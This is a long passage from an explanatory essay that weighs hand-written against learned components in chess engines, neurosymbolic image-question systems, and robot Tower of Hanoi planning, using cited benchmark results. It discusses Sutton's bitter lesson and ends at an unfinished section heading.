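Stockfish is still the strongest engine. It beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the 2025 TCEC final (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*). In 2026, Leela did not reach the final, and Stockfish won its 12th consecutive title by beating Reckless, another alpha-beta engine with a small network, 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

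The Computer Chess Rating Lists put Stockfish further ahead of Leela. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes their ratings for 19 April 2026, which were 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. That 208-point lead predicts a score of about 77% for Stockfish, far more than it scored in the 2025 final. Leela depends on graphics processors, so its strength varies a great deal with the hardware the organisers provide.

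General language models are much weaker players. Chess Bench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games, with a range of 1895 to 2096, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 after 11 games. These ratings are on a different scale from the engines' ratings, so the exact gap is unknown, but it must exceed a thousand points. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind explains that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of calculating through millions of positions.

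Queen, a model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, feeds what Leela's network computes about a position into a small language model, which writes out a move and the reasons for it. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026), Queen's rating is 2697. Without the chess network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The chess network alone rates 2987, so attaching the language model lowered the rating by 290 points. The language model lets Queen explain its moves, but nearly all of Queen's skill comes from the chess network.

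### Which hand-written parts are left

| Part | Deep Blue and Stockfish 11 | AlphaZero and Leela | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Which lines to search | Hand-written rules | Learned move probabilities | Hand-written rules |
| Judging a position | Hand-written features | Large network | Small network |

Sutton's account fits the bottom row very well. People spent decades refining the hand-written evaluation, which helped until a learned one replaced it, and the engine then improved faster. Nothing in the table suggests that hand-written evaluation will come back. The failure of searchless chess to catch up is also consistent with his account, because he recommends search as well as learning. It is evidence against the stronger view, which he did not argue, that a system needs only a single trained network.

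The top row modestly supports the hybrid side. Every strong engine relies on an exact, hand-written program for the rules, and nobody has gained anything by removing it. But this program contains no knowledge of how to play well, and it works only because chess has a short, complete rulebook, which kitchens and roads lack.

People still dispute how an engine should choose which lines to search, and the hand-written approach is winning. Stockfish's pruning rules contain chess knowledge, such as the value of a captured piece, while Leela takes the fully learned approach and uses its network's probabilities to choose which moves to examine. Leela has been available since 2018 and its networks have improved greatly, but it lost every TCEC final it played against Stockfish from Season 23 to Season 28, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to a list in the forum thread *TCEC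 S29 Superfinal* (2026). These results don't isolate the effect of how lines are chosen, because the engines also differ in network size, search algorithm and hardware.

Leela's developers have not relied on computation alone either. AlphaZero's convolutional design, in which each square exchanges information with its neighbours, is poorly suited to pieces that act across the whole board. In Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), they describe replacing it with a transformer modified for chess. According to Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post*, the strongest of these transformers was nearly 300 Elo better than their strongest convolutional network when both played without search. Convolution, one of the few built-in notions Sutton approved of, suited chess less well than the modified transformer.

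Stockfish's pruning rules also differ from Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation because people propose changes to them and keep only those that pass large-scale testing. Volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the old and new versions, and the project accepts a change only if the results pass a statistical test. One 2024 adjustment to the rules for searching some moves more deeply, recorded in Stockfish's *Releases*, passed after 26,136 games, with 6,564 wins and 6,305 losses. That gain of between 3 and 4 Elo is too small for any grandmaster to notice by eye. With more computation, the project can test more ideas and detect smaller gains, so these hand-written rules can keep improving as computation grows, which Sutton argues hand-written knowledge usually fails to do.

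## Questions about images: neural perception joined to logic programs

Unlike a chess engine, which receives an exact description of the board, a system that answers questions about a photograph receives only pixels. Sutton recounts that hand-written rules for identifying objects in images performed far worse than learned networks. The classic neurosymbolic design therefore uses a network to name what is in the image, such as "a red cube" or "a 7", and a fixed program written by people to reason over those names.

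The hard part is training the network. Labelling every object in every image is expensive, so the training data usually contain only final answers. For example, the network may have to learn what a 7 looks like from pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum.

### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) connected the network to the digit-adding program through neural predicates. A predicate is a named relation, such as "image X shows digit N", and a neural predicate takes its probabilities from a network's output.

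Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being an 8, and the second a probability of 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 0. There are four possible pairs of digits.

- 3 + 5 = 8, with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- 8 + 0 = 8, with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- 3 + 0 = 3, with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- 8 + 5 = 13, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

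The program assigns a total of 8 the probability 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. If the training label is 8, only the combinations 3 + 5 and 8 + 0 remain possible, and the probability of 3 + 5 becomes 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78. The label therefore raises the probability that the first image is a 3 from 0.7 to about 0.78, and the probability that the second is a 5 from 0.6 to about 0.78.

Training moves the network towards these updated probabilities. The loss for this example is −ln 0.54, or about 0.62. The network computes a raw score for each digit, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a raw score is the current probability minus the updated one, so gradient descent raises the score for "3" in proportion to 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08 and the score for "5" in proportion to 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. One step moves the network only part of the way, but the same network reads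 every image, and over thousands of pairs only the correct reading of a 3 fits all the sums in which a 3 appears.

DeepProbLog computes the derivatives automatically by storing them alongside each probability. When the program needs two facts together, DeepProbLog multiplies their probabilities and applies the product rule to the derivatives. When either of two alternatives is enough, it adds the probabilities and adds the derivatives. Standard backpropagation then carries the derivatives back through the network, so the logic program needs no access to the network's weights.

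Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain network that saw both images side by side and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster, within a few thousand training steps, and ended with a higher score. A variant of the plain network that processed the two images separately did better, but still worse than DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog had an advantage because a person had programmed addition into it, while the plain network had to learn addition as well as the digits.

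The stronger result is that a system trained on single digits could add three-digit numbers after a small change to the program, with a modest loss of accuracy because reading errors accumulate. The plain network could not add numbers of this length. In another test, the program contained the bubble-sort algorithm, and a network only had to decide whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of up to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error.

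### What the logic costs

Calculating exact probabilities takes a lot of computation. Two digits have 100 possible combinations and five have 100,000, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of symbols. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the logic into a compact circuit that shares repeated steps. Scallop (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) is a language based on Datalog, a logic language used for database queries. It can keep only the most probable ways of deriving an answer. Li and colleagues tested it on eight applications and found that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best existing models, with less data and shorter running times.

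In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) timed these systems on the same tasks, including the digit sum and a single fixed question (whether a red shape lies above a blue circle) asked of 2,000 synthetic images. They also tested DomiKnowS, which treats knowledge as constraints for an optimiser to satisfy, and LEFT, in which a language model writes a logical formula for each question about an image.

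| Framework | Digit sum, training (ms per example) | Image question, training (ms per example) | Image question, answering (ms per example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 5.84 | 755.13 | 363.81 |
| Scallop | 6.50 | 13.17 | 22.66 |
| DomiKnowS | 37.72 | 81.02 | 60.52 |
| LEFT | not applicable | 6.19 | 3.44 |

On the digit sum, DeepProbLog and Scallop take about the same time. On the image question, DeepProbLog is 57 times slower to train, probably because its exact engine has to evaluate every ordered pair of objects under every combination of colour, shape and position. Exact logic is thus already slow on a toy problem with only a handful of shapes per image. The comparison covers time and memory and doesn't show which framework is more accurate. Sinha and colleagues also complain that most frameworks leave users to write the code that turns raw data into symbols, which they think puts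 developers off.

### Coloured shapes and a tenth of the data

The best-known evidence that symbolic components reduce the need for training data comes from Jiayuan Mao. She told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about coloured objects, while her neurosymbolic system needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with 1% as many.

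*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) tests a system of the same name on CLEVR. The dataset has 70,000 computer-generated training images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with about 700,000 questions such as whether a red object has the same shape as a purple one.

A detector first finds the objects, and a network turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Each concept, such as "cube" or "red", is also a vector, and the closer an object's vector is to it, the higher the probability that the concept applies. A second network translates the question into a short program made of operations such as filtering objects by colour, finding what is to the left of something, or counting. Hand-written code runs the program. Every intermediate result is a list of probabilities, one for each object, so the system can send slopes back to the vision network as DeepProbLog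 does. The choice of program is all-or-nothing, so it has no slope, and the question parser learns by trial and error instead, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| System | Accuracy with all training data | Accuracy with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Concept learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |

MAC is an end-to-end network. TbD is a more revealing comparison because, like Mao and colleagues' system, it follows an explicit program for each question, but it uses trained networks to carry out the steps. TbD did worst of the three with little data, even though it had learned from 700,000 annotated programs. Mao and colleagues attribute their system's advantage to programming the execution of each step, which leaves only the concepts to learn.

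The tenth refers to images. The concept learner trained on 5,000 of them with 20 generated questions each, or 100,000 questions, about a seventh of CLEVR's 700,000. Its object detector had also trained on 4,000 CLEVR images in which the objects were already outlined, and Mao and colleagues found it essential to present the questions in a hand-designed order from easy to hard. The 2019 comparison goes no lower than 10% of the data, so the 92% figure rests on Mao's remark. A later overview, *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025), puts the lead over all rivals at 14%, but the 2019 table shows 30 points over the closest one, a variant of MAC at 68.4%.

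The concept learner also generalised better than TbD to larger scenes and longer questions. After training on short questions about scenes with fewer than six objects, it scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of every size, while TbD fell from 98.8% to 91.9%. Both systems' question parsers had already trained on the full range of questions, so this tests vision and execution. When Mao and colleagues added a new colour, purple, with only 100 images, the concept learner reached 93.9%, about 6 points above TbD.

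CLEVR suits this design unusually well because its makers generated the questions from programs, so a small set of hand-written operations covers every question. Mao and colleagues also tested the concept learner on real photographs with questions written by people, where it only matched the ordinary networks. This much weaker result fits Kaelbling's warning that symbols lose accuracy where rules have many exceptions.

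### Right answers from wrong symbols

A system that learns only from final answers may get them right while misnaming everything in the image. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut and give a small example. Suppose the training set has two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. One network could read every digit correctly, while another could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The second network would compute 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so it would have the same perfect accuracy on these sums as the first despite misreading every digit.

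Two more training examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove the problem. The first is correct only if the network reads 5 as 5, which determines 4. The second then determines 3, and therefore 2. In general, if one network reads each image separately, it can learn the correct symbols from answers alone when the rule gives a different result for each symbol paired with itself. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different totals, so DeepProbLog's digit task avoided this problem. A rule that outputs only whether two bits differ gives the same result for two 0s as for two 1s, so the network can swap every 0 and 1 and still get every answer right.

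Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car will still stop whenever it should. An engineer then adds an exception that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. In an emergency, the car meets a pedestrian, the network labels the pedestrian as a red light, and the car drives on. A formal check of the rules would find nothing wrong, because the rules are correct. Such errors weaken the claims that neurosymbolic systems give readable explanations and that engineers can reuse their parts.

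Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies. The most direct is to label some of the symbols. This works well on simple benchmarks, but labels cost money, and in the worst case ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of symbols. Another remedy is to train on two tasks at once. If the network must get both the sum and the product of the digits right, the false reading above fails, because 3 × 6 is 18 and 4 × 5 is 20. Engineers can also add rules that separate concepts, such as a rule that red and green lights are never on together. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will break that rule whenever somebody crosses in front of a green light.

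Some remedies need no labels but catch fewer errors. One requires the network to redraw the image from its symbols, which stops it from using one symbol for two different digits. The network can still mix up which symbol stands for which digit, so the false reading above would remain. Another remedy trains five to ten networks that satisfy the rules in different ways, and treats a symbol as unreliable where they disagree. This warns the user of possible errors but doesn't correct them.

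The remedies have worked poorly on realistic images. Researchers have tried four of the ten, including direct labels for the concepts, on a set of dashcam images called BDD-OIA, and none prevented all the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues consider finding a remedy that works without costly annotation an open problem.

### General models in place of trained networks

Shortcuts arise because the network starts with no meaning for "red light" and learns whatever meaning the program allows. A foundation model, a large model already trained on general images and text, starts with a meaning for the term. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) keeps the symbolic program but replaces the specially trained network with a foundation model, which is given a written instruction and a few examples but no further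 training.

They used five benchmarks. The task in Sum5 is to add five handwritten digits, and in HWF5 it is to evaluate a handwritten expression with three digits and two operators. In CLUTRR, it is to work out how two people in a short story are related. CLEVR is the dataset Mao used. In Leaf, the task is to identify a plant's species from a photograph, using a decision tree that people wrote based on the leaf's edge, shape and texture. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, and every row from Qwen2.5-VL down is for a prompted model joined to a program.

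| Model that names the symbols | Sum5 | HWF5 | CLUTRR | CLEVR | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop's trained networks | 97.5% | 96.6% | 40.0% | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 7.5% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59.5% | 3.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 79.0% | 25.0% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 39.0% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 54.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 82.5% | 14.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 33.5% |
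| InternVL2.5 78B | 83.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.5% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 50.9% |

On CLEVR, the small models do far worse than Scallop, but the gap closes as model size increases, and the largest models beat Scallop by 13 to 15 points, as Sutton would predict. On CLUTRR, even the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beats Scallop, and the largest model leads by 39 points. None of the models compared with Scallop had been trained for either task.

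On the other three benchmarks, the trained networks still outscore the best prompted model, by about 11 points on Sum5, 26 on HWF5 and 31 on Leaf. The best trained system on Leaf was ISED, another method of this kind, at 82.3%. The gap mostly narrows as the prompted models get larger, but InternVL's largest model scored zero on HWF5, below its smaller versions.

Mao's concept learner, a stronger specialised system than Scallop, scored 98.9% on CLEVR in 2019, higher than any prompted model in the table. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in their details, but it means that the general models overtook Scallop and not the best trained system.

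Since the program adds without error, Sum5 measures only how well a system reads digits. Ignoring mistakes that happen to cancel, Scallop's 97.5% on five digits means reading about 99.5% of single digits correctly, and GPT-4o's 86% means about 97%. Stein and colleagues suspect that Scallop's network owes part of its lead to quirks of the dataset. In one example, they and Gemini read the last digit as a 1, while Scallop's network gives the official answer, 2. When they added slight noise to the images, the trained system lost 21 points on HWF5 and 11 on Leaf, while the prompted one lost 6 on each. With enough noise, Gemini overtook Scallop on Sum5 as well. Still, 99.5% is ordinary for a small network trained on these digits, so most of the lead probably comes from real skill at reading them.

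The lead on Leaf is more doubtful. Stein and colleagues took leaves that Scallop classified correctly and Gemini did not, and asked ten people whether the Scallop network had described them correctly. They rejected its description of the edge in 58.8% of cases and of the shape in 60.0%, and hardly agreed with one another about texture. The network had apparently learned to output whatever edge and shape led the decision tree to the right species. Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination. The term covers reasoning shortcuts, but also cases in which the program itself is flawed and only a false symbol yields the expected answer.

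*Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025), an alternative version of the paper, gives an example from CLUTRR in which Benjamin is the uncle of Timothy, Timothy is the father of William, and William is the father of Connie. The benchmark's answer is that Benjamin is Connie's uncle. Gemini extracted the facts correctly, but the hand-written program could not derive a relationship from them and returned "unknown". Scallop's network wrongly extracted that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program concluded from this that he was Connie's uncle. Scallop's network had the true facts for none of the CLUTRR questions that only Scallop answered correctly, and for 14% of such questions on CLEVR.

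All these experiments kept the hand-written program, but on two of the five tasks, training a special network to feed it was no longer useful. This supports Sutton on perception, where a general model improves with scale and needs no knowledge of the task beyond a prompt. It doesn't show that the program is dispensable. The whole system mostly improved as the model grew, but the Leaf decision tree and the CLUTRR rules limited the score even when the model named the symbols sensibly, and a better model can't fix flaws in the program.

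Stein and colleagues accept that training is still useful in fields with little public data and on devices too small to run a large model. Scallop's digit reader is far smaller than a 72-billion-parameter model and reads digits better.

### Removing the program

For the remaining test, Stein and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer the same CLUTRR and CLEVR questions on its own, reasoning step by step in words without a program. They sorted the CLUTRR questions by the number of reasoning steps required, from about four to ten. Accuracy stayed high on longer questions with the program and lagged behind without it. Results on CLEVR were similar. This is a proper ablation, and it favours the symbolic part most clearly on long chains of reasoning, where a small chance of error at each step adds up.

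However, Google has released several stronger generations of Gemini since 2.0 Flash, and models now reason at much greater length before answering. This experiment therefore cannot show whether the program would still help a model of late 2026 on these questions.

Stein and colleagues also let ChatGPT write its own program for a CLEVR question. It produced the wrong code, and they warn that this approach can do worse than using no program at all. LEFT, the fastest framework on the image question that Sinha and colleagues timed, already has a language model write the logic, but only for questions about what is in an image. Stein and colleagues consider recognising the symbols largely solved, and expect progress to come from working out which symbols and which program a question needs.

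## Robots solving the Tower of Hanoi: a planner against an end-to-end model

A robot that drops a block early in a task has to deal with it in later steps, whereas a program that misreads one photograph can still read the next one correctly. Roboticists have traditionally split long tasks between a planner, which chooses the sequence of actions, and a controller, which turns each action into motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces both with one network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements.

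*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with a stack of discs on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The player has to move all the other discs off the largest one before moving it, and then move them back on top. The shortest solution for *n* discs therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 15 for four.

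A neurosymbolic system with a planner solved the three-disc puzzle in 95% of attempts, while the better of two VLAs solved it in 34%. Most of this gap has little to do with planning.

### What an action rule looks like

Classical planning treats the world as a list of facts and assumes that every action has a known effect on them. Its standard language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the kinds of fact and the possible actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them. One action, written here for illustration, is enough for the Tower of Hanoi:

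```
(:action move
  :parameters (?block ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (on ?block ?from) (clear ?block)
                     (clear ?to) (smaller ?block ?to))
  :effect (and (on ?block ?to) (clear ?from)
               (not (on ?block ?from)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

The words with question marks are variables, and "clear" means that nothing lies on top. Duggan and colleagues used coloured blocks instead of discs and three marked areas of a table instead of pegs. Suppose a small red block sits on a medium green one, which sits on a large blue one in the left area, and the task file declares every block smaller than every area. The planner may move red to the right area, because both are clear and red is smaller than the area. The move adds the facts that red is on the right area and that green is clear, and deletes the facts that red is on green and that the right area is clear. Green can't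 move to the right area next, because the area is no longer clear and green is not smaller than red, so it can only move to the middle area.

A planner chains such moves together until it reaches the goal. Size fixes the order within a stack, so an arrangement is a choice of area for each block, which gives 27 arrangements for three blocks and 81 for four. Duggan and colleagues used the planner Metric-FF, which doesn't have to try them all because it estimates how far away the goal is. It does this by solving an easier version of the task, in which actions add facts but never delete any.

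Metric-FF is as general as a SAT solver, so the action rule contains all the knowledge of the puzzle. How Sutton's argument applies here depends on who wrote that rule.

### How the two systems learned

In this hybrid, a program worked out the rules from labelled demonstrations. Duggan and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm picking up a block and placing it. None showed a solution to the puzzle. People labelled the transitions between states in these recordings and linked the demonstrations together, so that the system had a record of which placements were possible. The system turned this record into a graph of states and skills, merged equivalent states, and used a logic solver to find a PDDL description that fitted the graph.

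The hybrid also learned small controllers for the steps within each action. These are diffusion policies, networks that start from random noise and refine it into a movement. At run time, the user specifies the start and the goal, Metric-FF produces a plan, and the controllers carry it out.

The VLA was π0, an open model from the company Physical Intelligence, already trained on a large collection of robot recordings. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions with three of the four available blocks and half starting from random legal arrangements. They made two versions. The end-to-end VLA received the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" throughout. The guided VLA received one command at a time from an outside planner, such as to pick up the red block. Duggan and colleagues always gave the guided VLA the shortest correct plan, so any failure had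 to come from carrying the plan out.

| | Hybrid | End-to-end VLA | Guided VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Each percentage comes from 50 attempts. Fine-tuning the end-to-end VLA used about 81 times as much energy as training the hybrid and took more than a day and a half on the same graphics card, against 34 minutes. Both amounts of energy are small, about 19 kilowatt-hours for the VLA and a quarter of a kilowatt-hour for the hybrid. They exclude the much larger amount used in π0's original training, which its developers can spread over many tasks.

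The energy used in operation may matter more, especially for a battery-powered robot. The hybrid ran without a graphics processor and drew 19 watts, while the VLAs drew about 115. Energy per attempt divided by success rate gives about 23 kilojoules per three-block success for the end-to-end VLA and 0.87 for the hybrid, a ratio of 27.

### Testing the explanation

Even with perfect plans, the guided VLA did not solve the puzzle once. This is direct evidence against the explanation suggested by the results above, that the VLA could not work out the sequence of moves.

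The success rates for single moves suggest a different cause. If each move succeeds independently with probability *p*, seven moves in a row succeed with probability *p*⁷.

- Hybrid: 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%, against 95% observed
- End-to-end VLA: 0.87⁷ ≈ 38%, against 34% observed
- Guided VLA: 0.596⁷ ≈ 3%, against 0% observed

With 50 attempts, all three differences are within the range of chance. On three blocks, then, unreliable movement can explain nearly the whole gap, and mistakes about which move comes next can explain only a few points. The match is partly luck, because the moves weren't independent. The end-to-end VLA tended either to fail within the first 4 of the 14 pick and place steps or to finish the puzzle. But Duggan and colleagues reached the same diagnosis by watching the failures. The VLA usually retried after a missed grasp and missed the target position again.

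Because π0's developers had found that breaking a task into commands helped, the researchers had not expected the guided VLA to do worse than the end-to-end one. They suggest that the guided VLA moved less precisely because each command covered a variety of situations, and that the end-to-end VLA had partly memorised the three-block solution.

The four-block puzzle shows a different weakness in the end-to-end VLA, a failure to generalise. Over 15 moves, the same calculation predicts success rates of 86% for the hybrid and 12% for the VLA. At 12%, the VLA would succeed about six times in 50 attempts, and the chance of seeing no successes is roughly one in 700. With three blocks, the first move takes the smallest block to the right area, but with four it has to go to the middle. The VLA carried it to the right, as in its training data, and on average completed less than one of the 30 steps.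 The hybrid needed no new rule because its existing one also applied to a fourth block.

The guided VLA also moved the first block to the right when instructed to place it in the middle. It had learned this trajectory so thoroughly that a correct instruction didn't change it, so a better planner could not have fixed the error.

The hybrid and the VLAs used the same two cameras, but only the hybrid passed the images through an object detector and a second model that estimated each block's position in three dimensions. Its controllers received those positions relative to the gripper, with irrelevant blocks filtered out. This is the sort of hand-designed simplification that Sutton's critics defend, and it probably explains much of the 99% success on single moves. Duggan and colleagues did not test the hybrid without the planner or a VLA with the detector's coordinates, so their results can't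 show how much each part contributed. They also kept a default setting in π0's fine-tuning software that was wrong for this data, but they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

Duggan and colleagues also asked three models that accept images to write the plan from pictures of the start and the goal. Two small open models never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 produced the shortest plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%, taking about a minute per plan. They conclude that such models are unreliable planners, but GPT-5 came close to being reliable with no training on this task. If the hybrid's controllers had carried out GPT-5's plans, they would have solved the three-block puzzle roughly 80% of the time (0.84 × 95%). A few lines of code can detect an invalid Hanoi plan, so the system could also have requested another. If GPT-5's errors were independent,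 two tries would yield a valid plan about 97% of the time.

### The dispute over Apple's towers

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus said the Tufts study vindicated a paper from Apple. He acknowledged that the hybrid was purpose-built, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation needs.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that language models without code failed at the Tower of Hanoi once it had eight discs. They gave four kinds of written puzzle to models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and asked them to list every move. Claude was still nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, and beyond a certain puzzle size the models wrote less reasoning,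 although most had plenty of room left.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Models can only write a limited amount, and some stopped early, saying they wanted to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they did so with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm figure. He also pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three.

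Marcus reported that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mathematical errors. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he showed that output limits could not explain the failure at eight discs, a puzzle that takes only 255 moves. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, that is 2,550 tokens, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had a budget of 64,000. In his corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. His point about impossible river crossings still stands, because it is a mathematical fact.

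Marcus called the success with code "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", and added that Apple had wanted to learn what the models could do unaided, much as a teacher may ban calculators in an exam. This is a fair defence of Apple's test, but barring code makes the test less relevant to anyone choosing between complete systems, because a model that can write code would normally do so.

The compounding of errors that explains the robots' failures also matters in the written puzzles. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.999 would complete 73% of five-disc puzzles, 28% of seven-disc ones and 8% of eight-disc ones. The decline Apple measured was steeper, but compounding alone can look like a collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test with ten discs whose labels were shuffled to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy again collapsed as the models had to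 write more moves, and the curve fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning. According to The Decoder, a Spanish team's replication had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, which worked fairly well up to seven discs and failed from eight.

If small errors are the problem, a system can correct them as it goes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 discs, a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves. Their program asks a language model for one move at a time, showing it only the information that the move requires. It asks repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and it throws away answers whose format looks suspicious. If the model is right with probability *p* and its wrong answers all agree, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

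1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the chance of an error on each move is about one in a million, so the system solves the whole puzzle about a third of the time. With *k* = 4, it does so about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without error, using relatively small models that don't reason at length.

People divided the task into single moves, and an ordinary program counted the votes, so this is also a learned model inside a hand-written structure. But the structure contains no knowledge of the puzzle's rules, and it benefits from better models, which need fewer votes because their *p* is higher.

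Voting only works when errors are random. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the optimal strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and had them carry it out one step at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step with up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, the model made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and there more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. Letting the model look eight steps ahead whenever its votes disagreed raised the largest puzzle it could solve from 11 pieces a side to 13.

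### Whether language models can plan

Duggan and colleagues linked GPT-5's invalid plans to the views of Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. He argues that language models cannot plan reliably on their own but can help if an outside program checks their plans, an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo. Newer results affect these two claims differently.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested the claim about planning ability, and later added models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight PDDL domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. They also made a disguised version of every task by replacing names such as "truck" with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The language models could not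 use tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes on one processor core.

| System | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and Seipp helped to write Scorpion Maidu, which won its track of the competition, so they had no motive to make the planners look weak. Language models went from zero to the top of the table within a few generations, as the bitter lesson would predict. They also came to depend less on familiar words. When the names in the tasks were disguised, GPT-5 lost a quarter of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%, although Gemini recognised four of the eight domains from their structure.

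The planners still lead in some domains. In a planetary rover domain, LAMA solved 34 of 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Planners also use far less energy, often needing only seconds on a single core. Corrêa and colleagues asked for any valid plan, and they note that classical planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest one. Both kinds of system can easily handle the Tower of Hanoi, so a robot with Metric-FF would gain no accuracy from a large language model and would use much more energy per plan.

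Kambhampati's claim about checking has held up better. A classical planner that finds no solution in time returns nothing, whereas a language model may return a plan that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues could count the models' successes only because a separate program, VAL, checked every plan against the rules and discarded the invalid ones. Better models make such failures rarer but still need an outside check, as Belle and Marcus argue about constraints in general. The checker is small, takes little compute, and doesn't need improving as models do.

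### Planning in simulated homes

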